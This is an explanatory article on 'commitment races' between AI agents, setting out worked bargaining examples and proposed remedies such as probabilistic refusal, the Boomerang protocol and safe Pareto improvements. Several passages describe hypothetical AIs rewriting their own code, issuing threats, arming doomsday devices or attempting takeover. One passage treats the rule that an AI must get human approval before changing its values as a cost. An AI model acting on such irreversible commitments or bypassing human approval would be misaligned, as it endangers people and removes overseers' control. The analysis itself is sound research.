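In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs think briefly about game theory, and each changes its code to resist and heavily punish bullies. Neither means to exploit the other, but they define bullying differently. One counts it as bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution would give. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the efficient division that gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

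An invented example shows how little they need to disagree. Suppose two AIs, A and B, have 100 units to divide and get nothing if they fail to agree. A's utility is the number of units it receives, x. B's utility is the square root of its share, √(100 − x), so each further unit adds less to B's utility than the one before.

The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, x√(100 − x). This is largest when 2(100 − x) = x, which gives A 66.7 units. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A and B the same fraction of the most each could gain, which is 100 for A and √100 = 10 for B. Setting x/100 equal to √(100 − x)/10 gives A 61.8 units.

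| Rule | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 61.8 | 38.2 |
| Equal shares | 50 | 50 |

If A has bound itself to demand 66.7 and B has bound itself to demand 38.2, their demands exceed the 100 units available by only 4.9, but both get nothing. Each can sincerely regard the other as the bully. If B had bound itself to equal shares instead, it would demand 50, and the demands would total 116.7.

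Agents with different ideas of fairness can still make compatible demands. If A had adopted the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B the Nash solution, they would have asked for 61.8 and 33.3, leaving 4.9 units unclaimed. But a self-interested agent is likely to favour the rule that gives it more, and if both agents do that here, their demands are incompatible.

### Reasons to doubt the race

A commitment can influence only someone who knows about it, and an opponent may refuse to look. If Carl wears a blindfold, Anna gains nothing by throwing out her steering wheel. A critic of Kokotajlo's argument suggests that Carl could also carry a laser scanner that beeps to indicate whether Anna has swerved. He could then avoid a crash without giving her a reason to discard the wheel.

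Kokotajlo replies that wearing a blindfold is a commitment to act on one's present beliefs. A driver with a scanner also loses to one who wears only a blindfold and drives straight. If Anna and Carl each expect the other to carry a scanner, they may both drive blind and crash. The critic adds that when agents interact only by predicting each other, either can decline to simulate the other, and that the two will bargain only if both expect to gain. Kokotajlo answers that the rival can still predict an agent that declines. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that an AI should not simulate the other side before making its own commitment, but its author has since reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument.

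Power may also matter more than bargaining position. A threat can win concessions only up to the size of the harm threatened, and an agent strong enough to do you great harm may have little need of your cooperation. On this view, blackmail matters mainly between agents of similar strength, or where destroying things is much easier than creating them. Kokotajlo agrees that power matters more, and that bargaining might not count for much on Earth if one AI were far more powerful than the rest, but he points out that agents would still be under pressure to commit early. The objection does little to reassure anyone who expects several AIs of comparable strength.

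Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among humans, but the same may not be true of AIs. Humans can hardly ever bind themselves for life, whereas an AI might do so by altering its code, and others might find its threats easier to believe. Kokotajlo adds that some AIs may be harder to retaliate against and may care less about reputation, and that humans do threaten and fight one another where no authority restrains them. In later discussion he was more hopeful. He observed that most people would pay a ransom for someone they love, but kidnapping is not a major problem in most countries because governments suppress it. He thought that AIs no better than humans at handling threats would most likely squabble, agree on norms and eventually form a stable government, though he still considered the risk unacceptably high.

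Others expect superintelligent AIs to be clever enough to avoid the race. Kokotajlo replies that they might make their commitments before they become that clever. Soto adds that the problem grows as AIs become more capable, because they also have to predict more capable rivals. Soto estimates a less than 50% chance that superintelligences will easily coordinate without falling into commitment races.

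The strongest objection is that an updateless agent doesn't need to hurry to commit. When it receives a threat, it can work out what it would have committed to if it had considered the situation beforehand with its present intelligence, and then do that. Others may find it harder to predict, which would weaken its position, but it doesn't have to plan for everything in advance.

Kokotajlo doubts that anyone can say exactly what this imaginary earlier self should know. If it knows that threats are coming whatever it does, it will commit to giving in, and the agent is a coward again. If it knows too little, it will often commit to things that look stupid in retrospect. With Omega's coin, the earlier self obviously should not know the result of the toss. An agent facing a threat has to decide whether its earlier self should be unaware of only the threat or also of the existence of such rivals,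 and that choice may determine whether it resists or gives in.

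## Proposed ways out of the race and their costs

### Refusing some of the time

An agent that always gives in to committed rivals invites exploitation, but one that never gives in risks a war. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a middle policy in reply to Kokotajlo. Suppose Anna and Carl can share $10 but get nothing unless they agree. Anna thinks $5 each is fair, and Carl has committed to demanding $6. Anna agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. Carl then gets slightly less than $5 on average (5/6 × $6), so he gains nothing by asking for more, however early he committed.

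If Anna thinks Carl's fair share is f and he demands a larger amount d, she accepts with a probability just below f/d.

| Carl demands | Anna accepts | Carl's average | Anna's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | always | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 | just under 83% of the time | just under $5 | $3.33 |
| $8 | just under 63% of the time | just under $5 | $1.25 |
| $9 | just under 56% of the time | just under $5 | $0.56 |

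This policy costs Anna money too, since she averages $3.33 instead of the $4 she would get every time by always giving in to the demand for $6. About one time in six, she has to turn down $4 that she could still take, which nobody who respects separability would do. So only someone who can be resolute, or who has bound herself in some other way, can follow the policy.

The policy would greatly reduce the damage when the two AIs clash over how to divide 100 units. A demands 66.7 units, the Nash share, while B thinks A's fair share is 61.8, the Kalai-Smorodinsky share. B accepts with a probability just below 61.8/66.7, or about 93%, so they fail to agree about 7% of the time instead of always. If B thought equal shares were fair, it would accept only 75% of the time.

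It also matters how far below f/d Anna sets her probability of accepting the $9 demand. If she sets it only slightly below, demanding $9 costs Carl almost nothing when he meets her and gains him $4 whenever he meets a coward, so he may as well demand it from everyone. If she sets it five percentage points below, Carl averages $4.55 against people like her, and the demand pays only if he expects more than about 10% of people to be cowards. But the extra refusals also cost Anna money.

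In the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a reader applies the idea to Chicken. The drivers should first try to agree on something like a coin toss to decide who swerves. With the payoffs used earlier, a toss is worth 0 to each of them. If Anna has thrown out her steering wheel instead, Carl should drive straight just often enough that she wishes she had agreed to the toss. If he drives straight with probability r, her average payoff is (1 − r) − 10r, which is below 0 once r exceeds 1/11. A crash risk of about 9% therefore cancels her gain from the trick, but it also lowers Carl's average payoff from −1 to about −1.8.

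### When the other side has its own idea of fairness

The policy deters Carl only if he knows about it and adjusts his demand. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher on conflict between AIs at the Center on Long-Term Risk, objects that he may do neither. Carl can reason as Anna does. If he compromises whenever others resist, he loses bargaining power, so he too may adopt a firm rule, and his may be unfair. Soto similarly suggests that the other player may punish any standard of fairness too far from its own. Suppose Carl believes he is owed $6 and has bound himself to destroy something of Anna's whenever she refuses. She then loses more than the $4 each time she refuses, and he does not change his demand.

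In the discussion of Soto's post, Yudkowsky answers that an agent who punishes others in such a perverse way loses by it, so a rational agent should rarely meet one. DiGiovanni replies that the punishment may follow from a commitment that looked worthwhile when the agent made it. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) argues more generally that although conflict always harms the parties, an agent that is unsure about its rivals and has extreme enough preferences or beliefs may still decide beforehand that the risk is worth taking.

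DiGiovanni seems to be right that Yudkowsky's answer assumes too much about what each side knows when it commits. But this does not make such commitments common. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* itself gives a reason to expect few of them, because a wider range of agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one. DiGiovanni has since added that only an agent with little to lose would probably want them.

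Yudkowsky described what he would do in one game, but Wei Dai, who had been thinking about the problem on and off since 2009, did not know how to turn this into a decision theory, even informally. Many conflicts lack the obvious measure of a fair share that exists when bargaining over a sum of money. Wei Dai suspects that the real solution may be for everyone to try to win the race as cleverly as possible, or some messy mixture of racing and trading. Yudkowsky granted that he could not resolve a structural issue, and that he had meant to describe properties a solution must have rather than derive one.

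### Kokotajlo's later view

Kokotajlo agreed with Yudkowsky about how a rational agent would behave. His narrow definition of consequentialists excluded an agent that turns down $4 to discourage unfair demands. But he was less sure that the AIs people build would behave this way. Experts asked for a theory of rationality usually offer one in which each agent makes its best response to the others. Developers might build such a theory into an AI, or the AI might absorb it early on, since it works well enough when no other agents are around.

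He came to think that perhaps no simple decision theory does well among many different agents that can study one another and modify themselves, and that many ordinary people might do better there than the best simple rule. So he suggested looking at less tidy designs, such as a wise human adviser with good tools, or an expected-utility maximiser with a constraint against being exploited.

To apply the constraint, the AI would use a classifier that detects whether an imagined situation counts as exploitation, and it would avoid actions classified as giving in to exploitation. An oversensitive classifier would make the AI turn down good deals, and a clever rival may look for a form of exploitation that the classifier misses. Kokotajlo thinks such gaps may not be a hard problem, because a rival intelligent enough to search for them in detail would probably beat the AI anyway. He would also let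 the AI revise the classifier through moral and philosophical reasoning, provided that it applied the existing classifier to that reasoning too.

DiGiovanni's objection about unfair rivals also applies here. Kokotajlo answers that nobody can exploit an agent that never gives in, since exploitation has to benefit the exploiter. But he accepts that a rival already committed to punishing resistance can still make the agent very unhappy. With enough such rivals, resisting may do the agent more harm than good.

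He also proposes that an AI put off thinking in detail about what hostile rivals might commit to until it has found a good way to bargain. Meanwhile, it could keep learning about the world and about bargaining in general. This makes it easier to avoid both committing too early and learning too much, if the AI can tell which thoughts are dangerous without having them. But waiting can also rule out some deals. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that some deals benefit both sides only while they share the same uncertainty. Two rivals with equal chances of winning might agree that the winner will leave the loser a third of everything, but once they know who has won, the winner has no reason to sign.

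On the whole, Kokotajlo expects AIs to handle these conflicts better than humans do. Bullying works only against agents that give in. If many agents have defences against exploitation, a bully wastes resources on fights, and the others may join forces against it. Few agents start out as consequentialists in his narrow sense unless someone builds them that way. AIs can also learn from human history, which includes cultures where people swore binding oaths and lost status if they broke them.

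Wei Dai was not persuaded, because humans often give in to threats, and AIs that learn from humans or defer to them may be no better at resisting. The threats they face may also be unlike anything in human experience. Present-day exploiters have to keep their victims alive and reasonably content, because they need their labour and fear rebellion. A superintelligent exploiter could instead demand that its victims build an AI with its own goals and hand everything over. Kokotajlo agreed that much of the risk comes from AIs that defer to humans and AIs that humans build as naive consequentialists.

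### Commitments that leave room to learn

One remedy is to make commitments conditional. Two programs that can read each other could each commit to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if and only if the other has made the same commitment, so neither can take advantage of the other. This is less effective when the two sides want different agreements. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, imagines two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource and cannot immediately check what the other has done. Each might add a condition that it will withdraw its demand if the other's turns out to be incompatible. But a rival that sees this condition can demand more and wait for the withdrawal, so each AI has a reason to leave the condition out.

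A 2023 protocol called Boomerang is meant to avoid this problem by controlling how agents make commitments. Agents publish their commitments through a shared system, perhaps a blockchain or an international body, and no commitment binds until a fixed delay has passed. Before the delay ends, each agent submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment. An agent may make its decision depend on another agent's only if its own commitment takes effect later than the other's.

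Suppose Anna publishes, one second after the start, a commitment to drive straight. Carl publishes the same commitment a second later, before he has seen hers. In ordinary Chicken they would crash. Under the protocol, with a delay of one minute, Carl can submit a sealed decision to withdraw his commitment if Anna does not withdraw hers. Anna submits a decision to keep hers. When they reveal these decisions, Carl's commitment lapses and he swerves.

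The delay also gives the drivers time to find an outcome that is better for both. In the protocol's version of the game, the second driver loses 20 if he swerves, because a hedge ruins his paintwork, and the first driver gains 10. He could instead offer to stop, declare her the braver one and pay her 1, in which case he would lose only 1 and she would gain 11. A further rule lets the first driver withdraw on condition that the second driver keeps this later promise, so she doesn't have to give up her advantage first.

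Boomerang still rewards whoever publishes first, but it confines the race to the beginning and makes losing it less dangerous. Its main weakness is that agents can bind themselves elsewhere. If Carl can throw out a physical steering wheel, he does not need the shared system. For the system to work, everyone would have to find it easier to use or more convincing than the alternatives, and the powerful agents who gain most from ruthless commitments would have the least reason to join. An agent that came second might also refuse to withdraw, to build a reputation for ruthlessness. Or an agent might announce its decision publicly and pay a trusted go-between to submit it, which would make the sealed decision credible too soon.

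Open-minded updatelessness, also proposed in 2023, changes how the agent reasons. The agent is still updateless, but when it thinks of a possibility it had never considered, it adds that possibility to its earlier beliefs and works out the best policy again. Suppose an agent has resolved to pay Omega and then hears for the first time of No-mega, who rewards people for refusing to pay. An ordinary updateless agent may be unable to change its policy. An open-minded one works out the probability it would have given No-mega if it had known of the possibility from the start, and stops paying if that probability is above about 33%.

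This removes the worst consequences of committing in ignorance, but it does not settle Kokotajlo's question of what the earlier self should know. When an agent first sees a rival that has committed to a threat, it learns of a new possibility and also learns an ordinary fact about the world, and it has to decide how much of this to add to its earlier beliefs. In the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a defender of the approach says that an agent can drop its open-minded policy if it has specific reasons to expect harm from it. If the agent has no such reasons, the defender sees no better option than keeping the policy.

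### Learning without being led

Soto's 2024 post explains why these remedies keep running into the same problem. An agent that responds to what another agent does can avoid a crash, but it also gives the other agent some power over its actions. There are many intermediate options, in which an agent responds to some information and ignores the rest.

Soto argues that an agent can't escape the problem by learning everything and then deciding which information to use. That decision would depend on everything the agent had learned, including what its rival has committed to, so the rival could still influence it. If the decision does not depend on that information, the agent has been updateless about it. Yudkowsky objected that a properly updateless agent never has to fear information, because its policy already covers how to respond. Soto agrees, but points out that the past self still has to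 choose which responses to allow, and it may choose badly because it knew little. Different past selves will also choose differently, and no rule works for all of them.

One reader suggested a compromise in which an agent is updateless about what it observes but not about what it works out. Such an agent would pay Omega after a coin toss, but would refuse if the result depended on a digit of pi that it had since calculated. It would never have a reason to avoid thinking, though the reader accepted that it would lose in some cases. Soto doubts that the line between observing and calculating is sharp, and adds that the compromise would be safe only if other agents adopted it too, because a rival could otherwise exploit what the agent works out.

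It is also unclear which kind of agent would do best in the long run. Soto compares an updateless agent that always drives straight to a gambler who stakes too much on each bet. The agent wins a lot when its rivals back down but may be destroyed when they don't, so agents that learn and adapt might outlast it. But agents that adapt may lose most of their resources to those that exploit them.

Soto concludes that a general solution is unlikely but thinks practical ones may still work well. Agents may find that most topics are safe to think about, and developers could step in if they see a young AI about to make a naive commitment. There is more reason for hope than the theoretical result suggests, because AIs need to cope only with the rivals they are likely to meet.

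### Limiting the damage from a clash

The 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* assumes that commitments will clash and proposes a way to limit the losses. Two agents each commit to a share of a pie without looking at the other's commitment. If each demands 49%, there is no conflict. If each demands 51%, each has also committed to destroy whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus another 0.5% of the pie for each percentage point by which its own share falls short of 51%. If both end up with x%, then x = 49 − 0.5(51 − x), so each gets 47%.

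The second part of the punishment prevents agents from gambling without risk. If the agents destroyed only the excess, one of them could demand 70% in the hope that the other had asked for 30%. If it was wrong, it would still get 49%, so it would lose nothing by demanding more. The further punishment reduces what an agent gets when its gamble fails, but it also reduces what the agents get when they honestly disagree.

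The post's original advice, to commit before simulating the rival, has fared worse. Its author first lowered the estimated chance that this works to 75%, because an agent might imagine its rival accurately by accident. A potentially fatal flaw emerged three days later. An agent could add an exception to its commitment, promising to yield to any rival that committed before it could have known about the exception. This looks like a clear gain, because the exception helps the agent when it meets such a rival and does not encourage more rivals to commit this way. But if everyone adds the exception, rivals that commit without knowing about it win again.

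A critic thinks the exception would not last. A rival that makes itself immovable has chosen to do so, and refusing its demand punishes that choice. If yielding became common, more agents would disguise themselves as innocent early committers, and others would learn to refuse all of them. The author found this plausible but was unsure how the refusals of a much more complex agent could influence a simple one that cannot simulate it. The remaining proposal, the rule for keeping small clashes small, doesn't depend on settling this dispute.

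Safe Pareto improvements do not, in principle, require the agents to share any idea of fairness. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves no side worse off, however the original bargaining would have gone. DiGiovanni's agenda describes two kinds. In one, the agents agree that if bargaining fails, they will accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. In the other, an AI gives its successor a surrogate goal, such as a strong dislike of something harmless, and makes the successor as willing to give way to threats against this goal as to threats against its real goals. A rival then has a reason to threaten to bring about the harmless thing, and nobody loses anything that matters if it carries out the threat.

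In an example from the agenda, two AIs are negotiating over the values of a successor. A demands 50% whatever happens. B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. These demands are incompatible, so both face disaster. Each AI then replaces its program with one that makes the same demand but, if the other has made the same change and they still fail to agree, tries to take over without a doomsday device. They may still fight, but both prefer that fight to the one they would have had. If only one AI has made the change, it falls back on its original program.

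DiGiovanni and two colleagues also set out conditions under which each agent would choose to take part and would end up no worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other's demand. In the clash over 100 units, A demands 66.7 and would get 61.8 if it conceded to B, while B demands 38.2 and would get 33.3 if it conceded to A. A fallback that gives them 61.8 and 33.3 wastes only 4.9 units. The table compares this fallback with the other remedies. In the random refusal row, A makes the demand and B responds. The proportional punishment row applies the 2025 rule to the same two demands.

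| | A's units | B's units | Units lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bound, no remedy | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Random refusal (average) | 61.8 | 30.9 | 7.3 |
| Proportional punishment | 56.9 | 28.5 | 14.6 |
| Fallback to conceded shares | 61.8 | 33.3 | 4.9 |

The fallback looks best, but it makes large demands safer. Suppose B raises its demand from 38.2 to 60 because it no longer fears getting nothing. B is still sure of 33.3, while A's guaranteed share falls from 61.8 to 40. A would then have been wiser not to take part. So each side needs some assurance that the other has not raised its demand because of the fallback. One test is whether B would have made the same demand if A had refused to take part. A stricter test is whether B would have done so if it had also known of the refusal in advance. An AI that would demand 60% whether or not its rival takes part passes the first test, but it fails the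 second if it would have demanded only 50% had it known there would be no fallback. Researchers have not settled which test is necessary.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists this incentive to demand more as one of three obstacles. Another is that an agent's willingness to take part may signal something about how aggressive it is, and the third is that the agents may want different improvements, reviving the original bargaining problem. The existing results also assume that agents commit independently, do not expect others to punish them for taking part, and can verify how a rival would have acted in other circumstances. The first assumption leaves out much of what defines a commitment race. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument holds without it, but has not yet checked this in detail.

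DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, and worries mainly that someone will rule them out too early. For example, developers may forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, which is a sensible precaution against misalignment. But the AI could not then adopt a surrogate goal if a war had killed everyone who could approve the change. Surrogate goals may also fail unless an AI adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments.

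### Testing current models

The agenda includes plans to test whether today's language models make these mistakes. Researchers would present a model with a negotiation and see whether it recommends irreversible commitments without considering safer ones, even when it has the time and tools to learn more. The tests would start with conversations, then move to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents, and then to richer settings such as Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of the board game Diplomacy. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior & reasoning* is a guide to the first stage of this work.

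DiGiovanni's informal impression is that current models reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material. But a model that gives bad advice about commitments in a conversation might not rush to make commitments itself. To test the race directly, researchers would have to let agents choose when to bind themselves, vary how much they can learn about each other beforehand, and count how often their commitments clash.
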